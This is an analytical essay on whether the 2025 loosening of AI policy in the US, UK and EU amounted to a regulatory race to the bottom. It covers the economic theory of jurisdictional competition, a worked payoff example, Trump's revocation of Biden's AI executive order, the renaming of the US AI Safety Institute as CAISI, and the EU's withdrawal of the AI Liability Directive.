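# The 2025 loosening of AI policy in the US, UK and EU, and whether governments were competing to regulate less

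## What a race to the bottom in regulation is, and how to recognise one

In 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all moved towards lighter rules on artificial intelligence (AI). In January President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the main federal policy on the technology's risks, and in July the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for less regulation. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February and postponed a bill on the most capable AI models. In November the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying and simplifying parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

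Downward regulatory competition occurs when a government loosens its rules, or declines to make new ones, because its rivals have looser rules or might adopt them. It becomes a race to the bottom when every participant ends up with weaker rules than it would choose if the others did not loosen theirs. Similar laws could also result if the three governments acted for unrelated reasons, or if one of them pressured the other two. Telling these cases apart requires a model of how a race works and some idea of the evidence it would leave.

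### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "race to the bottom" began in American company law, and Swire (1996) traces its history in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*. A business can register in any US state, so New Jersey and Delaware relaxed their rules to win registrations. In 1933 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis called this a race "not of diligence but of laxity". In 1974 the law professor William Cary described a "race for the bottom", in which company managers gained at the expense of shareholders. Ralph Winter agreed that competition was loosening the rules but thought shareholders benefited, because a company under bad rules would struggle to raise money and might be taken over. Swire concluded that people use the phrase for two claims: that competition makes rules laxer, and that the laxer rules are worse. Proof that governments matched each other's lighter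 AI rules would establish only the first claim.

The economic theory of competition between governments began more optimistically. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, asked how a town could discover what public services its residents want, when each has reason to understate his wishes and hope that others pay. He answered that people reveal their wishes by moving. One family picks a suburb with good schools, another a town with a municipal golf course, and each town's budget comes to match the wishes of the people who chose it. Tiebout assumed that there are many towns, that residents move freely and know what every town offers, and that they all live on dividends, so their income doesn't depend on where they live. He also assumed that each town has an ideal size and recruits or sheds residents to reach it, and that no town's services help or harm its neighbours. He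 relaxed the last assumption later in the paper, because a town gains when its neighbour sprays elms against disease and loses when its neighbour polices badly. In serious cases, he thought some merging of authority might make sense.

Since Tiebout's residents need no employers, his towns cannot lose a factory. In 1988 Oates and Schwab, in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, built a model in which capital moves instead. Each jurisdiction chooses a tax on capital and a standard for local environmental quality. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, sets out the steps. Capital goes wherever it earns most after tax, while workers stay put. More capital makes workers more productive and raises their wages, but a jurisdiction has to give up tax revenue or clean air to attract it. If it taxes firms beyond the cost of the public services they use, such as police and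 fire protection, it drives out capital and loses more in wages than it collects. If it subsidises them, it spends more than the extra wages are worth. So each jurisdiction settles on a net tax of zero. It then relaxes its pollution limit up to the point where

*what residents would pay for slightly cleaner air = the wages they would lose by having it.*

When the net tax is zero, those lost wages are also the whole cost to society of the cleaner air. The local choice is therefore the best choice for everyone, and competition does no harm.

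Oates and Schwab showed that this result is fragile. If a jurisdiction has to rely on a tax on capital, each firm it attracts brings revenue as well as wages, so it will relax its pollution limit past the right point to get the revenue. Revesz adds that a jurisdiction that subsidises firms has reason to be too strict, because each new arrival costs it money.

In 1992 Revesz, then a law professor at New York University, used the model to attack a standard argument for federal environmental law, that states left to themselves would race to the bottom. *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz, 1997) restates the attack in reply to his critics. Revesz argues that states competing for industry are selling a good, the right to locate within their borders, and that anyone who thinks competition between sellers of other goods is healthy must explain why it would be harmful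 here. He accepts that bargaining between states and large firms can make rules too lax, but thinks it can as easily make them too strict. He also argues that a national minimum would not end the competition. Suppose one state is lax on pollution and strict on worker safety, and its neighbour is the reverse. If federal law forced both to be strict on pollution, the first state would relax its worker safety rules to win back the industry it lost.

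Swire replied that the argument assumes that officials can measure every cost and benefit, that pollution stays within the jurisdiction that produces it, and that politicians do what their citizens want. In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, Oates (2001) later noted that the efficient outcome also requires jurisdictions to be too small to affect the national market for capital and to set their rules without considering how their neighbours will react. Without those conditions, models typically produce rules that are too lax. He judged the theory inconclusive overall and thought the size of the distortion mattered more than whether it existed.

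The reassuring version doesn't fit AI policy well. The United States and the EU are large enough to affect where AI investment goes, and a handful of governments watch one another closely. Harm from a dangerous model can also spread beyond the country that built it. Revesz rightly treats cross-border harm as a separate problem from the race, because a country that exports its harm has little reason to prevent it, whether or not any firm can move. His point about worker safety applies better, since a government that leaves its AI law alone can still compete through tax breaks, cheap electricity or quick planning permission.

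### Investment and national advantage

These models are about investment competition, in which governments compete for mobile capital. In AI, that means data centres, offices and research staff. Much of the argument in 2025 was instead about strategic rivalry, in which governments compete for national technological or military advantage. This rivalry could lead them to loosen rules even if no company would ever move.

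In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country should drop safety rules that slow its developers, because reaching the most advanced AI first would do more for national security than oversight could. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that the United States would beat China by innovating faster, and that European-style rules would only burden its developers. In a speech at a Paris summit that February, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their militaries. The argument holds only if the lead lasts, the rules slow developers noticeably, and the lead adds more security than the loss of oversight takes away. Abiri thinks all three conditions are false, and other scholars dispute how far AI policy can be described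 as a race. But even if the argument is wrong, governments that believe it can still race to deregulate.

Abiri finds something similar in China. In July 2023 the government removed a blanket requirement for advance licences from its draft rules on generative AI, but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. He concedes that the evidence of motive is circumstantial, because the government deliberates in private.

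A government competing for investment has different rivals from one competing for strategic advantage. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in their *Introduction* to a set of studies on how free-market policies and democracy spread between countries, argue that when a country competes for capital, its economic equals matter more to it than the great powers do. A government that wants data centres should therefore watch the places where the same company might otherwise build. A government in a strategic rivalry should watch whoever could overtake it, which for Washington means China, even if few American AI companies would consider moving there. In practice, people mix the two arguments. Abiri quotes a March 2025 submission to the US government in which Anthropic, an American AI company, supported American dominance in AI and also warned that a shortage of energy might force developers to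 relocate overseas.

### A worked example

Suppose two countries each have AI activity worth 10, and each values strict rules at 5 for the harm they prevent. A country that loosens its rules while its rival stays strict gains activity worth 3. A country that stays strict while its rival loosens loses activity worth 7. The loss can be larger than the rival's gain because some of the activity may go elsewhere or never happen. The top row of the table shows what one country gets in each situation, and each later row changes one number.

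| | Both strict | This country alone is light | This country alone is strict | Both light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 15 | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Undercutting gains 7 | 15 | 17 | 8 | 10 |
| A new government values strict rules at 0 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Being the only strict country costs 3 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| As in the row above, with a threatened penalty of 3 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 10 |

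While its rival has strict rules, a country weighs the benefit of 5 it gets from its own strict rules against the gain from undercutting the rival. Once the rival has light rules, the country weighs that benefit against the cost of being the only one with strict rules.

With the starting numbers, 5 is more than 3, so neither country wants to loosen first. Each gets 15 if both stay strict, while a country that undercuts the other gets 13. But 5 is less than 7, so if one country loosens for any reason, the other does better to follow (10) than to stay strict (8), and both end up with 10 instead of 15. Simmons and colleagues describe the same pattern when they write that heavy regulation can last until one government "breaks ranks". Fear that a rival will loosen can also be enough to make a country loosen. If a country puts the chance of its rival loosening at *q*, it can expect 15 − 7*q* from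 staying strict and 13 − 3*q* from loosening, so loosening is better once *q* exceeds one half.

If undercutting gains 7, a country that regulates lightly on its own gets 17, which is more than 15. Each country now does better by loosening whatever the other does, so the race starts by itself. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if both had held back. Revesz says the supposed race among states has the same structure. Swire illustrates it with two states that begin at 7 on a ten-point scale of environmental strictness and end at 4, with the same number of factories between them and more pollution.

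In the third row only the government has changed. The new one puts no value on strict rules, so it loosens whether its rival is strict (13 rather than 10) or light (10 rather than 3). Undercutting always offered a gain of 3, but the previous government valued strict rules at 5, which outweighed it. A government that saw strict rules as a burden would loosen even with nothing to gain abroad. The new government's rival still values strict rules at 5, but it loosens too because it would otherwise be the only strict one. Only the rival has loosened mainly in response to competition. Strictly speaking, this is not a race to the bottom either, since the new government has the rules it wanted and gets 10, the same as if both had stayed strict.

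If the only strict country loses 3 instead of 7, it gets 12, more than the 10 it would get by loosening too, so it stays strict however light its rival's rules become. If the rival then threatens a penalty of 3, staying strict would bring only 9, so the country loosens. This is coercion, in which one government changes another's rules by threatening a penalty, such as a tariff. A government that only wanted to draw investment away from its rival would prefer the rival to stay strict, because the light country gets 13 while its rival is strict and only 10 once its rival has loosened. A government that demands the repeal of its rival's rules presumably wants something the table leaves out, such as lower costs for its own companies when they sell abroad.

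In each of these stories two countries end up with light rules, but the causes differ, and so would the remedies. With the starting numbers, neither country wants to cheat, so a believable promise from each to stay strict is enough. If undercutting gains a country 7, the promises need to be enforced. A government that puts no value on strict rules would see no point in promising to keep them. A country under threat needs protection from the penalty more than it needs an agreement on AI.

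### Other routes to the same result

Simmons and colleagues start by assuming that governments decide independently, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who says otherwise. The obvious independent cause is domestic politics, since elections bring in people with different beliefs and companies lobby. Revesz describes how lobbying could weaken rules even if no industry could move. Each person who breathes polluted air has a small stake in a standard, while the regulated firms have a large one and organise to protect it. Lobbying is harder to distinguish from competition when a firm threatens to leave. In May 2023, for example, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it might leave the EU if the rules proved too hard to follow. Such a threat may frighten a government into loosening its rules, or it may give a government that already wanted to loosen them a justification.

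A common shock moves several governments the same way without any of them responding to the others. Simmons and colleagues give the example of a change in world prices. In AI, it might be a recession or the discovery that companies cannot comply with a rule because the technical standards it relies on are late. In the worked example, a shock that changed the value of strict rules from 5 to minus 1 in both countries would lead each to loosen, even if the other did not exist.

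To show coercion, Simmons and colleagues require identifying who applied the pressure, evidence that whoever applied it wanted this particular policy, and a channel through which the pressure could work. Countries that depend more on the powerful government should also be more likely to give way. They note that some governments accept loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want outsiders to impose the conditions, so they can do what they already favoured and blame someone else. This can make pressure and consent hard to tell apart from outside. A powerful country may also influence others without threats, if its policy becomes the one that other countries arrange theirs around.

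Governments can influence one another without competing, through learning or imitation. A government learns when it adopts a policy because it saw the policy work elsewhere, so adoption should follow visible success. It imitates when it copies a respected peer, or adopts the view of a circle of experts, without much evidence of results. A government that loosened its AI rules in 2025 within months of another had hardly any results to learn from, but it could still have imitated.

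These causes can also work together. In one of the studies that Simmons and colleagues introduce, developing countries were more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors when their closest competitors had signed, which is competition. They were also more likely to sign if they borrowed from the International Monetary Fund, which may reflect pressure, and in years when such treaties were associated with more foreign investment, which looks like learning. The study concluded that competition was the strongest force, but did not rule out the others.

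### Four kinds of loosening

"Loosening" covers several different acts, and some are better evidence of a race to the bottom than others. Repeal, which ends a rule that is in force, is the clearest kind of loosening, though its effect depends on how much the rule required. Postponement delays a rule that a government has already adopted. It may be the first step towards repeal, or it may mean only that the regulator is not ready. Often the way to tell is whether the government keeps to the new date.

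Non-adoption means that a government drops or shelves a rule it had planned. This is the hardest kind to judge, because most planned rules fail for ordinary reasons such as lack of parliamentary time, and one has to show that the government would have gone ahead if it had not been competing with others. Relabelling changes names and emphasis but no one's legal duties. It takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so it is a natural way to please an audience, at home or abroad, without giving anything up. If relabelling were the only evidence for a race, governments would have been competing over language rather than regulation.

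A government can also keep a rule and enforce it less. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods found race-like responses of this sort among US states over 35 years of environmental enforcement. Most of the AI rules at issue in 2025 were too new to have an enforcement record, so this analysis has to rely on the text of the rules and the dates on which they apply.

### Five tests

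The order of events is the easiest thing to establish. A government cannot have followed a rival that loosened its rules later, unless it expected the rival to do so. If it loosened early for that reason, its papers should contain some trace of the expectation. In the worked example's starting case, the first government to loosen was better off staying strict, so something other than an existing gap between countries' rules must explain its decision, and the effects of competition appear in what later governments do. Publication dates can mislead, because officials may settle a policy months before they announce it.

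Public talk of a race is weak evidence that a race motivated governments, because the argument is useful to people who want lighter rules anyway. Abiri shows how it turns an ordinary policy choice into a question of national survival, and how OpenAI and Google used it in 2025 when they asked Washington to shield them from state laws. Internal assessments, leaked drafts and letters between governments are stronger evidence, especially where they name a specific foreign rule and a specific loss. So are admissions that embarrass the speaker, such as an official conceding that a foreign government had demanded the change. Public silence is also consistent with foreign pressure, since a minister under pressure has good reason to call the result simplification.

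Another test is whether the rule falls on activity that can move. Swire distinguishes rules on products from rules on processes. A California emissions standard for cars applies to every car sold in the state, wherever it was built, so a carmaker can't escape it by relocating. A limit on factory smoke applies only to factories inside California, so a firm can escape it by building in Nevada. The EU's AI Act is largely a product rule, since it covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market wherever they are based. A developer that moves its offices out of Europe but keeps selling there is still bound by it. Investment competition is therefore a poorer explanation for loosening the Act than for loosening a rule on data centres. It could still play some part, because companies can hold a product back from a market, and Simmons and colleagues point out that a rival's lighter rules put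 pressure on other governments even if investors are wrong to think those rules improve conditions for them. Strategic rivalry doesn't depend on anyone moving, so the test there is whether the rule slows a country's own developers more than its rival's.

Policy after the first move can also help show whether governments are racing. Oates reasoned that if American states were in a race, pollution would get steadily worse until the federal government stepped in, and no state would then go beyond the federal minimum. He found that many cities had cleared much of their smoke before the federal law of 1970, and that some states later adopted pesticide rules tougher than the federal ones. The equivalent test for AI is what governments did in 2026. A government that tightened its rules after a serious incident, while its rivals kept theirs light, did not fit the pattern of a race. If its policy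 changed with each election that brought in new leaders, elections explain more than rivals do. A government that loosened further each time a competitor did, and tightened, if at all, only when its competitors did too, would be evidence of a race.

Finally, one can compare governments that had a domestic reason to change with governments that did not. If a new administration repeals its predecessor's rules, the change of administration is enough to explain the repeal unless other evidence emerges. If a government of the same party, with the same ministers and the same stated plans, drops its own rules soon afterwards, domestic politics is a less likely explanation, and competition, coercion and imitation become more likely. The comparison should also include governments that kept their rules, particularly those that compete hard for the same data centres. It cannot rule out a common shock,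 which would also move governments whose politics had not changed. With only three governments to compare, separating a shock from a race depends mostly on the order in which they moved and on what their officials wrote when they did not expect the public to read it.

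## The US revocation of Biden's AI executive order, January 2025

The United States moved first, on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the day of his inauguration. Joe Biden had signed the order in October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government. It can place duties on companies only where Congress has passed a law that allows it, and a later president can revoke it by signing a new order. How much the revocation loosened AI policy therefore depends on how much of Biden's order had already affected companies.

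### What Biden's order required

Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assigns tasks to agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, had 270 days to produce guidelines for developing and testing AI safely. The Department of Energy had to build tools for checking whether a model could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Regulators of critical infrastructure had 90 days to assess how AI might make it easier to attack or more likely to fail. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy, classifies the order as applying mainly to government.

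The order's main requirement was that companies report information to the government. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to impose this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from firms to judge whether American industry can support national defence. The requirement covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that were, or could easily become, very good at seriously dangerous tasks. The order's examples were helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

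A company training or planning to train such a model had to describe the training and its protections against theft and sabotage. It also had to disclose who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. But nobody needed the government's permission to train or release a model, and the order set no minimum level of safety for models.

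Until Commerce chose its own thresholds, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The lower figure reflected a worry that a much smaller model could be dangerous if it specialised in biology. For clusters the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running flat out would reach the general threshold for models in

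10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days,

though in practice it would take longer, because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum.

Commerce put only part of this into effect. On 26 January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it thought were developing such models or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would report every quarter on any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months, and would have 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The bureau left biological models to a separate survey. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, and that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

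The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A second rule, which would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers, was also proposed but not finalised.

### What the revocation ended

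Trump revoked Biden's AI order as part of a long list in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Order 14148. He later counted 78 revoked orders and memoranda in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order is listed between one on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons for the whole list concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but not AI.

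Three days later, Trump signed an order specifically on AI, Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any measures that might obstruct American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as far as the law allowed. The advisers had 180 days to write a plan, which became the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise its two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. Fortune (2025) noted that the order did not name the policies that were supposedly holding AI back.

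The immediate change for developers was small. The only binding demand that had taken effect under the reporting section was the 2024 survey. The quarterly rule was still a draft, and Trump's general freeze on new regulations halted it. Commerce no longer had an instruction to send another survey, but it kept the legal power to do so. Its Federal Register notice traced that power to Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012 and which is not on Trump's list. Of the four kinds of loosening, this was the repeal of an order, but most of what developers escaped was a planned rule that Commerce now would not adopt.

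Much of the agencies' work also survived. ARI expected finished products such as NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI to last, and judged the immediate effect of the repeal "limited", although the group favours more federal work on AI safety. It thought the budget office's memos were in more danger because they restricted agencies' own use of AI that could affect people's rights or safety. The office replaced them that April, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, an online guide. Two agencies that enforce employment discrimination law withdrew their guidance on AI, though the law still applied to employers who used AI.

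Biden's order had produced at least one binding rule. Defense One (2024) reported that agencies had issued a final rule applying anti-discrimination requirements in health programmes to AI systems. But that rule governs health care rather than the training of models. A president also cannot undo a final rule without a new rule-making process.

### Where the decision came from

Trump had promised the repeal for more than a year. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, less than two months after Biden signed the order, he said he would cancel it on his first day and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican Party (2024) included the promise in its July 2024 platform, which called the order "dangerous", said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and supported instead AI development "rooted in Free Speech and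 Human Flourishing". The White House used almost the same phrase in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), its fact sheet for Order 14179, which also said Trump was "fulfilling his promise".

The complaint about left-wing ideas probably refers to the order's section on civil rights, where Biden committed his administration to "advancing equity" and said his AI policy would build on an earlier order about racial equity. Trump revoked both orders on the same day. In Order 14179 he accordingly called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". This objection is unrelated to foreign competition, since it would have applied even if the United States had been the only country developing AI.

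Other critics objected to how Biden had set AI policy. In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market think tank, described the platform pledge as a backlash against making AI law "by executive decree". Some Republicans in Congress thought the Defense Production Act was the wrong law for collecting reports from AI companies.

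The available evidence suggests that industry was divided. Fortune (2024) reported that J. D. Vance, then a candidate for vice president, had been influenced by his ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit AI regulation. But according to ARI, more than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, asked Congress to put the US AI Safety Institute on a legal footing. A company could welcome a government testing body and still dislike compulsory reports, but the largest firms were not asking Washington to dismantle everything associated with Biden's policy.

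### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute was the best-known part of Biden's AI policy to survive January. Biden's Commerce Department had announced it the day after he signed the order, but the revocation didn't abolish it because the department had created it inside NIST under powers it already had. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. His description was odd because the institute's guidelines were voluntary.

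CAISI kept most of the institute's practical work. It stayed in NIST and would still write guidelines, make voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. NIST already had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

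The institute's mandate did narrow. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name. The Commerce Department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable" risks. Its examples omitted AI evading human control, which Biden had listed alongside weapons and cyberattacks, though CAISI's staff could still study it because the list was not exhaustive. The department also emphasised foreign competition. It told CAISI to compare American models with those of adversaries, look for hidden vulnerabilities in adversaries' models, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". As in the worked example, demanding lighter rules abroad suggests that the government wanted to lower costs for American companies selling there, not to compete for investment.

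Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie is right about legal duties, since no developer gained or lost any, and in that respect the change was a relabelling. The institute's new tasks concerning adversaries and foreign regulation support Carvao's view that its priorities changed.

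Britain had renamed its own institute in February, almost four months earlier, but at most its example may have influenced the timing of the American change or made it easier to defend. The election had made a change likely before Britain acted. In late January, ARI predicted that the American institute would get "at the very least, a new name", one that stressed innovation and American leadership. Lutnick did not mention Britain in his statement.

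### Applying the five tests

The order of events makes it hard to argue that the United States was following its rivals. Trump made his promise while the EU was still completing the AI Act, more than a year before the British renaming and almost two years before the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act. The Washington Times (2024) predicted in July that the Republican approach would conflict with many policymakers' push for more regulation. China is a possible exception, since it had dropped its draft licensing requirement in 2023. But neither the Republican platform's passage on AI nor Trump's two orders mention that change or any other country's AI rules. They also give no sign that Trump acted early because he expected other governments to loosen their rules.

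The stated motives fit strategic rivalry better than competition for investment. In Order 14179, Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", a goal defined relative to other countries. The Washington Examiner reported that critics had also warned that Biden's order might cost the United States its lead over rivals such as China. Fear of China may therefore have made some Republicans more willing to see oversight as a burden.

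Biden had also justified the reporting rule as a way to keep the US ahead in AI. He wrote that the speed of progress in AI "compels the United States to lead", and his Commerce Department argued that it needed the reports partly to keep the American defence industry internationally competitive. Since both administrations wanted the US to stay ahead, that aim alone cannot explain the repeal. They must have differed over how much the rule slowed developers, or over how much oversight was worth. In January 2025 the White House published no estimate of any delay and did not name the rival it had in mind. However, its orders and fact sheet were written for the public, and internal papers might show a more specific fear.

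Developers could not easily have avoided the reporting duty by moving abroad. Commerce's draft covered anyone located in the United States and any company organised under American law, including its foreign branches, so an American developer that trained its models in Canada would still have had to report. The bureau expected reporting to take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. Even if one company had to do all of it, two or three full-time staff would be enough. No firm would move a laboratory to avoid that, and the work could hardly have slowed American developers enough for Chinese ones to catch up. Opponents had better reason to worry about later rules, since Commerce could change the thresholds and a future government could use the reports as a basis for stricter requirements.

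Trump's treatment of another Biden order, Executive Order 14141 on building AI infrastructure, is more relevant to investment. He left it in place in January 2025 and revoked it that July in an order meant to speed up permits for data centres, as the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* record. If the US was competing for investment that could go to other countries, it did so more through land, energy and permits than by repealing reporting duties.

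Later policy gives mixed evidence on whether the US was consistently loosening its approach to AI. The Action Plan continued the loosening, but in June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI security that includes some tasks the Congressional Research Service considers similar to those in Biden's order. The new order relies on voluntary cooperation from developers, so it did not restore the reporting duty.

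The comparison between governments is clearest here because one country changed its policy overnight. The United States had the same companies and foreign rivals on 21 January 2025 as on 19 January, but it had a new president, who had campaigned on the repeal. This resembles the row of the worked example in which a new government puts no value on strict rules. In that row, only the rival loosens because of competition, so if the American repeal started a race, the evidence should be in what London and Brussels did afterwards.

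## American pressure on European AI rules in 2025

The European Union had more AI law to loosen than the United States or Britain, and American officials spent much of 2025 pressing it to change its technology rules. If the EU relaxed its AI policy that year, it may have been competing with the United States or giving in to American pressure.

These explanations lead to different predictions. A government that wants to compete relaxes the rules that keep investment away or slow its own developers, usually for every company, and does so without waiting for a rival to complain. A government that gives in to a threat changes the rules its rival has named, in ways that help the rival's companies. It might exempt American firms and keep the rule for everyone else. It also has less reason to loosen its rules once the penalty is gone, as in the worked example, where only the threat made loosening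 worthwhile.

Some of the conditions that Simmons and colleagues set for showing coercion are easy to meet here. The American government applied pressure openly, and it had a channel, because European exporters need the American market and the EU relies on the United States for cloud services, AI and defence. It is harder to show that Washington wanted the specific policy change that occurred, so it matters which European laws American officials named. Coercion is also hard to show when a government gives way before anyone threatens it, because no demand is on record.

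### The Paris summit

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, European leaders were promising lighter rules before Vice President Vance spoke. On the first day the host, President Macron, said "We will simplify" and that Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world", according to Silicon UK's *France, EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth*. He promised to treat data centres, market authorisations and AI the way France had treated Notre-Dame cathedral, which it rebuilt at record speed under special rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, also promised simpler rules and business-friendly enforcement. The Gulf Times reported that Trump's repeal of Biden's AI policy had added to the pressure on the EU to regulate lightly.

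Macron was describing something close to downward regulatory competition, since he compared Europe's rules with other countries' and wanted to attract investors. But he was also promoting France to an audience full of investors, and part of his promise was faster permits for data centres. That part makes sense as competition for investment and doesn't imply that he thought the AI Act was driving data centres away.

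Vance spoke on the second day. He began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He credited America's lead to its "open regulatory environment" and predicted that the United States would receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028. He invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations". Up to this point he was trying to persuade them, which a government competing only for investment would have had no reason to do.

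Vance then warned that the administration was troubled by reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He did not threaten a specific penalty. He criticised two EU laws by name. He complained that the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, policed "so-called misinformation", and that some small firms had blocked European users to escape the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) described the speech as a rebuke to Europe's efforts to curb the risks of AI, which fairly describes its tone. The United States, like Britain, then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

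Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, defended the AI Act in her speech that day. According to AI News, she said it would give 450 million people one set of safety rules instead of 27 national ones, but added, "we have to cut red tape. And we will." The German broadcaster DW noted that she used the words "rules" and "regulations" only once. She was changing the EU's image more than its law, although within hours the Commission also announced that it was dropping a planned AI law.

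### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission listed the proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, adopted on 11 February. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. Verfassungsblog's legal analysis *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains how.

Suppose a company's recruitment software automatically rejects a woman's job application, and she suspects that it is biased against her ethnic group. In an ordinary claim based on fault, she has to show that the company or the developer did something wrong, that she suffered a loss, and that the wrongdoing caused the loss. The evidence is mostly in technical documents she can't see. Under the proposal, she could have asked a court to order the release of the relevant documents, even before suing, if she showed that her claim was plausible. If she then proved the fault and the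 loss, the court would have presumed that one caused the other unless the defendant proved otherwise.

The help had limits. Each country would have kept its own definition of fault, and courts would have had to protect trade secrets when ordering disclosure. For AI systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove. The proposal also seemed to exclude harm from decisions that humans made using an AI system's advice. If a recruiter had looked at the software's score and then decided to reject the woman, the directive might not have helped her, though according to Verfassungsblog, courts could have closed this gap.

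She would get little from the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as missed wages. Businesses would have faced different national laws on fault whether or not the AI Liability Directive passed, and Verfassungsblog concluded that its withdrawal hurt victims more than it affected companies.

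The directive had never become law, so its withdrawal was non-adoption, and the question is whether the Commission would have gone ahead without foreign rivals or foreign pressure. In its work programme, the Commission gave its reason as "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would consider a new proposal or another approach. It had proposed the directive almost two and a half years earlier, in September 2022, and hadn't abandoned it in the meantime. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the Commission sent Parliament and the member states an updated text in July 2024, which matched the finished AI Act and gave more responsibility to companies that use AI.

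Several events in the seven months before February 2025 could explain why the Commission withdrew the AI liability proposal. In his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi blamed fragmented regulation for holding the EU back. Trump won the American election in November, and a new set of commissioners, including Virkkunen, took office in December. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see EU’s AI liability law dropped*, reported that Virkkunen had pushed strongly for the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify rules for business, and that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, was not fully committed to defending it. This is the most specific account of the decision, and it describes a disagreement over priorities inside the Commission.

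Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in the European Parliament, objected most loudly. He called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", and Kroet (2025) noted that he had begun work on the rules only that month. It was early to rule out an agreement that Parliament had barely started to negotiate, although the Commission may have been thinking of the member states. Voss blamed industry lobbying, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Civil society groups wrote an open letter asking for strong liability rules. Parliament's consumer protection committee was divided, and some members welcomed the end of a law they thought "unnecessary and premature".

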